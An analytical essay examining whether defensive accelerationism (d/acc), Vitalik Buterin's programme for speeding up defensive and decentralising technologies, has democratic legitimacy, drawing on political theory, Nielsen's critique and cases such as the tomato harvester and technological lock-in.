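# Who decides which technologies to accelerate: the democratic legitimacy of defensive accelerationism

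## What defensive accelerationism is, and what makes a decision legitimate

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a programme for choosing which technologies to speed up. Its supporters want faster progress on technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power rather than concentrate it, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure computers and tools for checking claims online. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded Ethereum, introduced it in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain without a central operator, and Buterin regards d/acc as an extension of the blockchain community's values to other technologies.

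The essay was a reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "techno-optimist manifesto" had argued a month earlier that markets drive progress. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but disagreed about its direction. Buterin argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit will not automatically choose them, so choosing them takes "active human intention". The essay's examples were environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because of international agreements like the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Governments did much of the choosing in both cases, which limits what the examples show about choices made by private actors.

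The essay was also shaped by the attempt that month by the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin thought this made the company's governance look like an abject failure, because five unaccountable people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves. He thought many plans for protecting humanity from dangerous AI had the same flaw, since they give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will be used well. He offered d/acc as the alternative and wrote that the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. In January 2025, he restated the programme in *d/acc* (2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and contrasted it with technologies that leave "a singular elite" to decide what is true or good for everyone. Asking whether d/acc is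 democratic therefore tests it against a standard that Buterin himself set for it.

Buterin argues that defence helps democracy. Where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and somebody can pose as their protector and hold power permanently. Where defence is easy, small communities can keep their own rules. Switzerland, with its strong cantons and frequent referendums, survived partly because of its mountains. Technology might have a similar effect. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, the authorities have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a handful of favourable historical cases. The analogy is also imperfect because somebody has to choose a technology and pay for it, which was not true of the Alps.

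So "democratic" in d/acc mostly describes the world that the technologies are supposed to bring about, rather than how people choose those technologies. Buterin comes close to addressing how they choose when he praises pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement between groups who otherwise disagree, and suggests that such tools could democratize the institutions that work on AI. But a society can have excellent tools for collective decisions and still have no say in which technologies its donors and investors promote.

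### The older idea behind it

The idea of steering the order in which technologies arrive is about two decades older than d/acc. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that bans are unreliable, because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach could be fatal with something like a self-replicating machine. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, research on vaccines, sensors and protective gear should run ahead of biological weapons. He called this differential technological development. He added in parentheses that how much we can control the order depends on how we define "we".

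That parenthesis contains most of the political problem. In 2024, the host of a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggested to Buterin that the future is up to us. Buterin agreed, saying "It's up to us to choose," but neither of them said at that point who "us" was.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, gave the idea a more careful academic form and the slightly shorter name used here. Their model is climate policy, where the early arrival of low-emission technology reduces a harm that other technology causes. They ask funders and regulators to consider a whole portfolio of technologies and shift the relative timing of their development. This requires foreseeing the technologies' effects and being able to change their timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They present differential technology development as a way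 to generate options that then need wider scrutiny, not as a replacement for the broader governance of innovation.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin tells effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, that d/acc rebrands this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. If he is right, democracy is the main thing d/acc adds.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

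The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two senses of the word "legitimate". Sociological legitimacy means that people accept a decision or an institution. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its members believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Normative legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or shapes others. A government can lack that right even if it claims to have it and enough people obey for it to function.

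A survey can roughly measure sociological legitimacy. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see a single body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone delayed by ten years. The proposed monopolists included a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by two to one or more. Respondents to such polls select themselves, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. Even perfect samples would only have shown whom people trust, and whether any of those bodies had a right to the monopoly would still need an argument.

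Some philosophers ground the right to rule in the consent of the governed, and others in reasons that all reasonable people could accept. A third tradition, going back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, requires that the people concerned can take part in the decision as equals. This is the sense in which a choice of technology might be democratically legitimate or fail to be. Most of this writing is about states, and some of it ties legitimacy closely to coercion. John Rawls, for example, asked when citizens may use political power to force things on one another. On Rawls's narrow reading, the question hardly arises for d/acc, because a donor who pays for research forces nobody. The democratic complaint needs a wider reading that also covers decisions that shape other people's lives without commanding them. It seems fair that such decisions should need less justification than a criminal law does.

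Legitimacy is also different from being right. Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. An elected parliament can likewise be entitled to waste money on a useless machine. If a billionaire with no mandate pays for an excellent vaccine, the fact that it works does not show that the billionaire was the proper person to decide.

But results also count. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on how far those who govern respond to what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well the policies work. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, place the quality of the process between the two and judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. On the usual view in this literature, input and output can partly make up for each other. Citizens may forgive a lack of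 participation if the policy succeeds, or accept a failed policy that they voted for. A bad process can cast doubt on both input and output, though even a good one cannot make up for a lack of either.

A fund might pay for cheap virus sensors and publish every document about its choices. If no outsider helped to set its aims and the sensors fail, publishing the documents makes up for neither problem. If the sensors work, the fund can cite that result to justify its choices, but evidence that it secretly favoured a friend's company would undermine even that justification. Schmidt and Wood developed their framework for the European Union, where officials answer at least indirectly to elected governments, so it applies to a private fund only by analogy. They think process matters particularly when results are uncertain in the short term, and this point carries over well because young technologies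 are nearly always in that position.

### Buterin's theory of acceptance

Buterin had published a theory of legitimacy more than two years before d/acc, in *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021). He began with the example of Ethereum, which in early 2021 was paying more than $37 million a day in rewards and fees to the operators of the computers that secured it. The Ethereum Foundation, which pays for research and development, had about $30 million for the whole year. Buterin considered this a massive misallocation, but nobody could simply redirect the money. He used the word legitimacy for the social force that determined where it could go.

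He defines legitimacy as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance". An outcome is legitimate in a social setting if people there broadly accept it and play their part in it, and each does so because they expect the others to do the same. Driving on the right is the simplest case. Which side a country picks matters little, but a driver who switches alone risks a crash.

A fight over a blockchain called Steem shows how legitimacy matters. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, which held about 20% of its tokens. Users had long understood that the company would not vote with those tokens, and they held a vote to make this formal. Sun responded by taking control of the chain with the help of tokens held by exchanges. The users then copied the ledger to a new chain, Hive, leaving out the balances used in the takeover, and many applications moved with them. Sun had enough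 votes under the software's rules, but the users were unwilling to go along with him.

Buterin gives a non-exhaustive list of six sources of such acceptance. Brute force can produce it when everyone expects everyone else to be too frightened to resist. Continuity can too, since people tend to keep accepting what they accepted before. People may also accept an outcome because it seems fair, or because it came from a process they already accept. A process can also earn acceptance through performance, by producing results people like. The last source is participation, because people who helped choose an outcome want to stay consistent with their choice.

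The theory concerns only sociological legitimacy, and Buterin acknowledges that something can be legitimate in his sense even if you find it horrible. A dictatorship that delivers growth, the kind of regime he mentions under performance, fits his definition completely if officials carry out their orders and each citizen obeys because the others do. But the citizens had no part in choosing the ruler, cannot safely object, and have no way to remove him once the growth stops. Their acceptance explains why his orders work, but it does not give him the right to issue them. A follower of Thomas Hobbes might disagree, since Hobbes thought a sovereign who protects his subjects is legitimate even if he gained power by threats, but a democrat can hardly accept that view.

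For d/acc, it is also hard to say whose acceptance counts. The people involved in Steem were its users, who could leave. But a new vaccine or a device that cleans the air in schools affects many people who have never heard of Ethereum. A donor community's agreement doesn't show whether these people agree, and their silence isn't acceptance even by Buterin's definition, because they play no part in the arrangement.

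### Five questions to ask of any choice

If acceptance is too weak a test, we have to examine how a particular choice is made. Five questions cover most of what a democrat would want to know: who sets the criteria, who allocates the money, who is affected and can object, whether the choice can be reversed, and who answers for mistakes. These questions apply equally to ministries, foundations and funding algorithms.

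The criteria for choosing which technologies to accelerate settle a great deal before any money is spent. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom counts surveillance among the technologies that reduce a wide range of risks and sees a strong case for pursuing it vigorously. Buterin fears that surveillance combined with AI would leave opponents of a regime nowhere to hide. A fund that followed Bostrom and one that followed Buterin could back opposite projects, both in the name of protection. Experts can estimate what a camera network would prevent, but the people under the cameras have as good a claim as anyone to help judge how much privacy that is worth.

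Even when funders agree on criteria, they still have a lot of discretion. Two funders may both want protection from pandemics, but one may buy masks while the other pays for vaccine research. Buterin observed in 2021 that on most blockchains one organisation, or at most two or three, far outspent everyone else on public goods. These are things, such as open-source code, that many people can use at once and that are hard to stop anyone from using. He added that such an organisation will have blind spots even if it means well. Someone who values democracy will also worry about equality, because a large budget gives its holder far more influence than a vote gives a citizen.

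The power to object is different from the power to take part. A parent may not want to sit on a funding committee but still want a way to stop a trial in their child's classroom. General acceptance can hide this kind of objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tommie Shelby's point that institutions often lack legitimacy in the eyes of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust.

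Reversibility matters because every kind of decision-maker makes mistakes, and because the losers of a vote can accept the result more easily if they may win the next one. Steem's users could copy their ledger and start again, which nobody can do with a society. Buterin faces this problem when he recommends brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain directly to a machine, as a way for humans to keep up with AI. He grants that people worry about this path partly because it is irreversible and may favour the powerful, and he would like a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role in it, ahead of closed corporations and venture capital funds. That might well spread the benefits more widely, but it would not make the step easier to undo.

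Schmidt and Wood define accountability by three conditions: somebody provides information about what they did, others discuss it, and sanctions are possible in cases of misconduct. By Buterin's account, OpenAI's board failed the first condition by withholding its reasons. A foundation that publishes all its grants does better, but it is only partly accountable if nobody can question or penalise its directors. Voters can at least dismiss a government, though that sanction is clumsy.

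Most of this does not apply to an ordinary private purchase. Someone who buys an air purifier for the living room does not have to explain the criteria or the budget to anyone. Other people's right to object, and their interest in whether the choice can be undone, matter only to the extent that the purchase affects them, and a disappointed buyer can switch the machine off. Responsibility for harm still applies. If the purifier fills a neighbour's flat with ozone, the neighbour may have a claim against the owner or the maker. The purchase is mostly exempt because it affects few people, more than because the money is private. A donor who pays to change the air in every public building is also spending private money, but intends to affect everyone who goes inside.

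## The objection: unelected people steering technology for everyone

A donor who changes the air in every public building may do a great deal of good, but nobody elected that donor. The main democratic objection to d/acc starts from this fact. New technologies change how everybody lives, and under d/acc a fairly small number of founders, programmers and donors would influence which of them arrive first. The objection has four premises:

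1. Technologies order common life much as laws do.
2. Early support for one technology can shut out others, so people cannot easily correct the choice later.
3. The people who choose what to accelerate are few, they select themselves, and they are unlike most of the people affected.
4. Choices of this kind need authorisation from the people affected, or the choosers must at least answer to them.

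If all this is true, people who steer technology without being authorised or held accountable hold power they have no right to, even if they choose well.

### Who has raised it

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) made an early version of this objection in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, two days after Buterin's first essay on d/acc. Nielsen called the essay "a terrific vision". But he grouped d/acc with effective altruism and effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want technology to develop as fast as possible with few constraints, and described all three as "technocratic capitalism". He argued that in each, technology is something done to most people, however much they benefit from it.

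Buterin's picture of success in his January 2025 essay, *d/acc*, illustrates the worry. He imagines a dangerous virus appearing in 2042. Most people do nothing at first, because widespread air filtering and ventilation already give them some protection. That would be a big improvement on 2020, but Buterin does not say who decided to install the filters or whether anyone consulted the people affected.

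In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a related objection to research on existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group was setting the field's priorities according to its own unusual values, although the subject concerns everyone. The paper appeared two years before d/acc, but d/acc's central idea came from the field they were criticising.

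Few critics seem to have named d/acc and questioned its mandate in 2025 and 2026. The clearest is a sympathiser, writing roughly two years after Buterin's first essay, in the chapter *d/acc* of the online book *Technological Metamodernism*. The chapter is a dialogue whose main speaker points out that differential technology development presupposes a "we" who ought to steer technology. She considers this a political claim in the neutral-sounding language of risk. She also thinks d/acc relies mainly on "decentralized" and leaves "democratic" underspecified, because nobody has explained how diverse populations would decide together which technologies to accelerate.

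Other critics have had different targets. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticises e/acc, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises e/acc's blind faith in markets to guide technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses defensive acceleration, but mainly questions whether it would work, because defences would have to succeed against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling criticism he had received came from people in AI safety, who feared that powerful AI would arrive before the defences did, so society would also have to slow down dangerous work. This objection is about timing and would apply even if d/acc had a perfect democratic mandate.

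### Whether technologies are like laws

The political theorist Langdon Winner compared innovation with legislation in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In his most famous example, he wrote that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built low to keep out buses and the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on them to reach the beach. Later scholars disputed both the motive and the effect, partly because the rules banned buses from those roads anyway.

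Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is better, because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which handled tomatoes roughly, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty ones. It was also too expensive for small farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers had reorganised an industry about as thoroughly as a farm law could have, and the small growers had no say in it, even though the university was public.

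In *Democracy and Technology* (1995), Richard Sclove described what happened after houses in the Spanish village of Ibieca got running water in the early 1970s. Families gradually bought washing machines, and fewer women met at the village washbasin, where they used to talk while they scrubbed. The pipes had changed who met whom, though probably few of the women wanted to give them up. Sclove argued that citizens should be able to take part in shaping technologies with effects like these.

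Technology differs from law, however, in that a law usually comes with a penalty, while nobody fined the women of Ibieca for washing by hand. People can also change a technology by using it in an unexpected way, as the philosopher Andrew Feenberg emphasised, whereas taxpayers cannot change the tax code by how they fill in the form. In France, the telephone company distributed Minitel terminals mainly for looking up information, and users turned them into a way of sending each other messages. Feenberg thought that designs reflect the interests of the people who helped shape them, but that ordinary users can sometimes force changes later.

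The effects of a technology also depend on the rules around it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), a paper on AI and collective decisions, cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technology is a political choice. In their view, institutions and control over the technology determine whether it produces shared prosperity or enriches an elite. If they are right, the tomato harvester might have done less damage to small growers under different farm policies, and the person who pays for a machine is only one of several people shaping its effects.

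The comparison with law is accurate for some technologies and exaggerated for others. But supporters of d/acc can hardly reject it altogether, because Buterin's argument that defence helps democracy depends on technologies having law-like effects.

### Whether early support shuts out alternatives

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology that happens to gain a small early lead can extend it. Each new user may make it cheaper or more useful for the next, so it keeps attracting users, and a rival that might have been better never catches up.

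To see how a donor could cause this, suppose two methods of cleaning air both start at $100 a unit. Every doubling of total production cuts the cost of the first method by 20% and the cost of the second by 30%. The donor, who cannot know these rates in advance, orders enough of the first method to double its total production three times. Its cost falls to 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about $51. Three doublings would have cut the cost of the second method to about $34, but it still costs $100, so a school with a tight budget will sensibly buy the first.

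Nuclear power may be a real case of lock-in. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines in the 1950s, and the economist Robin Cowan argued that this head start helped the design dominate civilian power stations. Economists still disagree about how often locked-in technologies are worse than the alternatives. It is hard to know how good other reactor designs would have become if engineers had spent decades improving them.

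People do sometimes give up or restrict a technology after adopting it. Nielsen's examples are asbestos, DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He thinks we are quite good at this, even when the industries are enormously profitable. But it often takes a long time, and asbestos is still in many old buildings.

Early funding can also keep options open. If companies ignore a promising vaccine because they can't profit from it, a donor who pays for the research gives the public another option later. Open-source work also makes lock-in less likely, since a competitor can copy the design and change it. So far, open source is more a goal of d/acc than its usual practice. Buterin complained in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc areas, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were proprietary.

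The danger of shutting out alternatives is greatest for equipment with high fixed costs, shared standards or a long life, such as hospital ventilation, and small for a phone app that checks whether a photograph is genuine. Timing is also a problem, because a technology's effects are hardest to foresee when it is easiest to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### Whether the choosers are few and unusual

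The acknowledgements in *My techno-optimism* give some idea of who was around d/acc at its beginning. Buterin thanks eight people, including the technology founders Juan Benet and Jaan Tallinn, the investor Sriram Krishnan and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. This is weak evidence, because commenting on a draft is very different from allocating money, and some of these readers disagree strongly with one another about AI. Still, they don't represent the range of people who would be affected by technologies such as air filtration.

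The reader in the *Technological Metamodernism* dialogue likewise describes d/acc as a small movement, "mostly crypto people and a few researchers". In response, the main speaker proposes better funding, prizes and more prestige for defensive work. The speaker adds that d/acc does not have to convert everyone, because 10% of talented technologists would be enough for significant progress. That may be true, but recruiting them would only enlarge the group that chooses. A movement with that many technologists could have a lot of power and still include almost no bus drivers or nurses.

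Nielsen doubts that open source solves the problem. In principle, anyone may change the code of the browser Nielsen uses, but few people have the skill and even fewer have the time and money, so in practice he has to accept what he is given. He fears that people will become "techno-chattel to toolmakers", however kind the toolmakers are. He considers the reply that a very capable AI could rewrite the browser for him, but expects this to restore only some of the lost control, because saying exactly what you want is a skill. That reply has become stronger since 2023, as AI can now do much more of the programming, but the skill of deciding what to ask for is still unevenly spread, and so is access to the best AI. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* warns that a citizen's capacity to take part in politics increasingly depends on which model they can run and who trained it.

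Small groups can do useful work without being typical of the public, as volunteer lifeboat crews do. Such differences matter when they lead the people choosing technologies to overlook something or weigh it strangely. A team of hearing engineers might design an excellent mask but forget that deaf people need to see lips. They could fix this by asking a few deaf people early on. Disagreements about values are harder to fix. If a town would rather spend its money on sick pay, so that infectious workers can stay at home, better research into masks will not show that the town is wrong. Nielsen points out that some of the greatest progress came from social changes like voting and civil rights, and people who build things for a living may be inclined to look elsewhere for progress.

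The people who choose which technologies to accelerate may also define the standard they claim to meet. Ben Green's introduction to the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) describes how this happened with "ethical" technology. One analysis he cites counted 2 prominent statements of AI principles from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green feared that companies could call themselves ethical without changing much, and he thought the real dispute was about who had the authority to define ethics. A fund that decides for itself what counts as defensive could end up in a similar position, although unlike a company it may have nothing to sell.

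### Whether the choosers need authorisation

One can accept everything so far and still think that d/acc's funders are within their rights. People don't always need permission to influence the world through an unusual and lasting choice; novelists, for example, don't. The objection therefore depends above all on the claim that choices like the funders' require authorisation or accountability.

A strict version of this claim goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who studied the risks of nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports his view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risks. An engineer may estimate how many infections a filter would prevent, and the public or its representatives then decide whether the filter is worth the noise and the cost. This division of labour is appealing but too simple for d/acc, because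 an inventor has to decide what to invent before there is anything to measure.

The usual defence is that people should be free to write software, do research and spend their savings as they like, and that requiring public approval first would seriously restrict that freedom. A student should not need a public vote to write a program for sending encrypted messages. This defence is persuasive when other people can ignore the program, but it weakens as an invention spreads to people who never chose it. Buterin's idea of freedom is also broader than this defence requires. In the 2025 essay, he wants people to be free from interference and to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own destinies. People who only receive technologies made by others may face little interference but still lack much of that knowledge and those resources.

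As defenders also point out, funding is not coercion, so a donor needs less justification than someone who uses force. But people can have power over others without it. Nielsen observes that Apple cannot imprison him and that he could, in theory, switch to something else, yet he finds it very hard to avoid Apple, Google and Microsoft entirely. Zwolinski (2026), in *The Enemy Is Power, Wherever You Find It*, argues from a liberal position that concentrated power is dangerous wherever it occurs. His opening example is a government body, Franklin Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration, but some of the pressure on businesses was informal, since those that refused to comply faced boycotts and public campaigns.

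Buterin cannot rely much on the distinction between state and private power. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, a summary of his essay *Balance of power*, he lists the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three centres of power that people have reason to fear when they become too strong. A foundation with a large enough budget seems to fall into one of these categories.

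Another reply is that somebody chooses every innovation. If d/acc disappeared, investors, companies and armies would still steer technology, mostly without asking the people affected. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the public would decide if d/acc didn't exist. But it doesn't show that d/acc's choices are legitimate, since the same objection may apply to those groups. The reply is also a little awkward for a movement that wants to improve on how they choose.

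The most practical worry, that a vote on every project would bring useful work to a halt, is surely right. Voters have no time to study thousands of grants, and a vote on a new virus test could easily come after the outbreak. However, the objection asks for authorisation or answerability, and a fund can be answerable without putting each project to a vote. It could publish its criteria before it spends anything, let outsiders challenge a grant, and have somebody independent review the results. Elected councils do not vote on every pipe a water company lays, but residents can complain about a bad one, and a regulator may fine the company.

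Advocates of democratic control face a harder problem, which is how to justify the procedure itself. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines arguments for giving the public control over the values that developers build into AI systems. One is that these systems may coerce people, and coercion requires justification. But a democratic process needs rules about who takes part and whether they vote or deliberate, and somebody has to justify those rules before the process can justify anything else, a difficulty known there as bootstrapping. In pandemic defence, for example, a new disease could affect everybody alive and people not yet born, and no existing electorate includes them all. A fund in California could consult Californians, but it is not obvious why they should decide for Kenya.

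The paper does not treat this argument as decisive, nor should it. Existing democracies also have imperfect boundaries, and we do not usually conclude that a dictator would be just as good. But the difficulty suggests that being answerable to several overlapping publics, such as patients, neighbours and the governments of affected countries, may be more realistic than a single mandate from humanity.

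The paper also considers rule by experts. If experts could properly justify their decisions to the people they coerce, the argument from coercion would no longer favour democracy over expertise. Some funders of defensive technology might like to answer the objection this way, but Buterin largely cannot do so consistently, because he objects to an elite deciding what is good on everyone's behalf.

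### Buterin's own test

Buterin may be d/acc's most demanding critic, because his complaint about "extreme and opaque power" could apply to any small group that steers technology. He recently applied it to people he admires. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied to the writer Scott Alexander, who had opposed a call for worried employees to quit the leading AI companies and warn the public. Alexander wanted to preserve room for what he called "plan C". In Buterin's summary, the companies that care most about safety race ahead of the others, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

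Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of other technologists. Both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get the powerful technology first. He suggests that in the average conflict, both sides may have good reason to believe they are right. If so, a group that imposes its own idea of justice on the others starts to look much like a selfish one. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also reports the essay's point that if several laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others as a threat, which could lead to an arms race.

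Critics can easily turn this argument against d/acc. Its funders also believe that some technologies are dangerous, that they can tell which ones are good, and that the good ones should come first. Other people with equally sincere views might choose differently.

But d/acc differs from Plan C in two important ways. Plan C would give one or a few companies a decisive lead over everybody else, while a d/acc donor who pays for an open-source vaccine has real but not extreme power, because the donor doesn't control who makes it and anyone can fund a competing one. Buterin also borrows from Alexander the idea of an asymmetric weapon, one that works better in the hands of people who are in the right. Alexander's example was logical debate, as opposed to violence. Buterin wants defensive tools to have a similar property, so that they are safe to spread without assuming that good people are in charge.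 An air filter comes fairly close, as it protects everyone in the room whatever they believe. It therefore matters less who holds the tool, although it matters no less who decided that the room needed a filter.

Whether the power is opaque depends on the fund. In the 2025 essay, Buterin describes resistance to public scrutiny in biotechnology as a mild but harmful form of centralised control. A d/acc fund that chose its vaccine projects in private would fail that standard, even if it open-sourced every finished vaccine.

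As an emergency brake on AI, Buterin would consider fitting industrial AI chips with a component that needs new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If the bodies withheld their signatures, all the chips would stop together, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. He wants several outside institutions to agree on stopping people and the same rule to apply to everyone, but he asks for nothing comparable when somebody wants to build or fund a defensive technology. The freedom to build explains part of this difference, but not all of it if the technology is meant for people who will have no choice about using it.

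### Building, subsidising and deploying

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between building a technology, subsidising it, and deploying it on people who cannot opt out. These are separate activities even for a single technology, such as a test that looks for new viruses in sewage, one of the defences that d/acc's supporters favour.

A laboratory that builds such a test should follow the ordinary rules on safety and research ethics, but it needs no public mandate. The freedom to build is a sufficient answer to the objection. Research that endangers outsiders before there is any product is an exception. Buterin notes that experiments that made viruses more dangerous, funded by several governments, may have started the Covid pandemic. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, but people who live near a laboratory have a claim to be heard if an accident there could kill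 them, even if the researchers describe the work as defensive.

Subsidies are harder to judge, and much depends on their size. A donor who pays for 5% of the research on sewage tests adds an option and leaves everyone else free to pursue others, but one who pays for 80% largely decides what the field works on, and young scientists will choose their topics accordingly. The objection has some force against this second donor, even though nobody is coerced. Demanding a public vote would be excessive, but the donor ought to publish the criteria, listen to outsiders who dispute them, and avoid conditions that would eliminate rival methods. This matters more if the early choice will be hard to undo. Tax relief on donations adds a further reason, since the public then bears part of the cost, though theorists of philanthropy disagree about what donors owe in return.

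Some subsidies need governments from the start. Nielsen's main practical question about d/acc is how to change the market so that safety is more profitable. He thinks the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He may be right, but if the extra money comes from taxes or from higher prices that the law protects, the decision belongs to legislatures in the ordinary way, and neither a donor nor a company can claim it as an exercise of private freedom.

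The objection is strongest when a technology is deployed. If a city monitors its sewage, residents cannot realistically opt out. They may welcome an early warning about a virus and still object if the police use the same samples to find streets where people take drugs. A body that answers to the residents, such as a city council or a public health authority, should decide whether to collect the samples, what to test for and when to stop. Offering to pay for the equipment does not give a donor the right to make these decisions.

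Official approval doesn't guarantee that a policy will be carried out well or that people will accept it. Many of the governments that imposed compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid were elected, yet Buterin blames those measures for a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades.

Testing technologies on volunteers first is a useful compromise. Buterin suggests that crypto communities could be early users and testbeds for d/acc technologies, because their members like trying new things and share many of its values. This is a good way to find out whether an air sensor works, and people who dislike the sensors can skip an event that has them in every room. It is much less useful for deciding whether a school should install them, because pupils have to attend and their parents may never have heard of d/acc.

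The boundaries between these activities can also move. Phones were once optional, and now it is hard to manage without one. Many of the technologies d/acc favours are more likely than most to stop being optional, because clean air and disease monitoring protect a population best when nearly everyone is covered. A funder who hopes for that result cannot treat the project as a private experiment until a city adopts it, because by then the designers will have settled most of the details and residents may only be able to accept or reject it.

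## Deciding that a technology is defensive

Before anyone designs an air filter for a school, someone has to decide that d/acc should support air filters, which mostly means deciding that they are defensive. No one officially decides which technologies count as defensive. Buterin's essays give examples, and other people can describe their own work in the same terms. He mentions in *d/acc* that some people who call themselves d/acc say their focus is "OFFENSE".

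### Four kinds of defence, and a longer list

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin sorts defensive technologies into those that protect the physical world and those that deal with information. Large-scale physical defence includes missile interceptors and resilient infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online during the war. He thinks the infrastructure is more underrated than the interceptors. Small-scale physical defence is mainly biological, and his examples include vaccines, masks, cheap virus tests and lamps that disinfect air with far-ultraviolet light.

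Vitalik Buterin divides defensive information technologies by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence protects against attacks where everyone can see who did wrong, such as a hacker emptying someone's digital wallet. When agreement is harder, as in arguments over whether a claim is misinformation, he calls the tools info-defence. One example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

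Info-defence covers cases where people disagree about who is attacking whom, and it is hard to call a tool defensive without settling that. Buterin partly concedes this, writing that he can be "justifiably accused of shoehorning" some of these tools into defence, since they help well-meaning people to agree rather than protecting them from anyone.

In 2025 Buterin added a second axis, running from "survive" to "thrive". He argued that defence alone would not make the world great, and that the two goals often rely on closely related science. Cheap imaging devices, for example, might help doctors treat tiny blood clots and help engineers build brain-computer interfaces. Research on viruses that linger in the body may explain Long Covid. There are signs that such viruses also contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and if they do, he thinks dealing with them may be key to solving ageing. He also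 counts brain-computer interfaces as info-defence, because they could let people communicate their thoughts and intentions in much more detail.

Buterin had recommended brain-computer interfaces in 2023, but as a separate answer to the problem of superintelligent AI. The new axis brought them and longevity research into d/acc itself. They may well deserve funding, but a technology isn't defensive just because it is related to one that is. Beer and the hepatitis B vaccine are both made with yeast, but beer doesn't protect against hepatitis. The distinction also matters politically, because supporting urgent work on pandemics doesn't mean agreeing to a world of much longer lives or connected brains, which many supporters might not want.

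### Facts and values in the label

Buterin uses "attack" broadly, to mean doing something to people that goes against their interests and that they feel they have to react to. A technology favours defence if it makes attacks easier to resist, preferably without help from a large central authority. Whether a technology does this is partly a question of fact.

Whether a technology is defensive depends largely on what each side has to spend. A $1 million bank security system favours defence if thieves then need an extra $5 million to break in, but not if they can get round it with a $10,000 program. It also depends on who will use the technology and how quickly defenders act. A company can use a program that finds security holes to repair its own software, and a criminal can use the same program to break into a hospital. The hospital gains if it installs repairs within a day, but if it takes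 a year, the criminal may gain more. Buterin accepts that a technology can play different roles over different periods.

A technology's effect also depends on what people combine it with. A missile shield alone hurts nobody, but a country that also has missiles may think it can strike first and survive retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that might undermine nuclear deterrence. The paper's doubts about d/acc rest partly on biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to stop. Threats of retaliation do not deter suicidal terrorists, so the defences would have to work. Attackers could therefore have the overall advantage even if a funder were right about every technology it calls defensive.

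Other parts of the judgement depend on values. A supermarket that undercuts a corner shop acts against the shopkeeper's interests, and the shopkeeper feels a need to react, but few people would call this an attack. We don't count it as one because we think shops have to put up with competition, which is a view about whose harm counts and when. Judging risks, such as the loss of privacy under a camera network, also depends on values.

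### Buterin's admission and Nielsen's counterexamples

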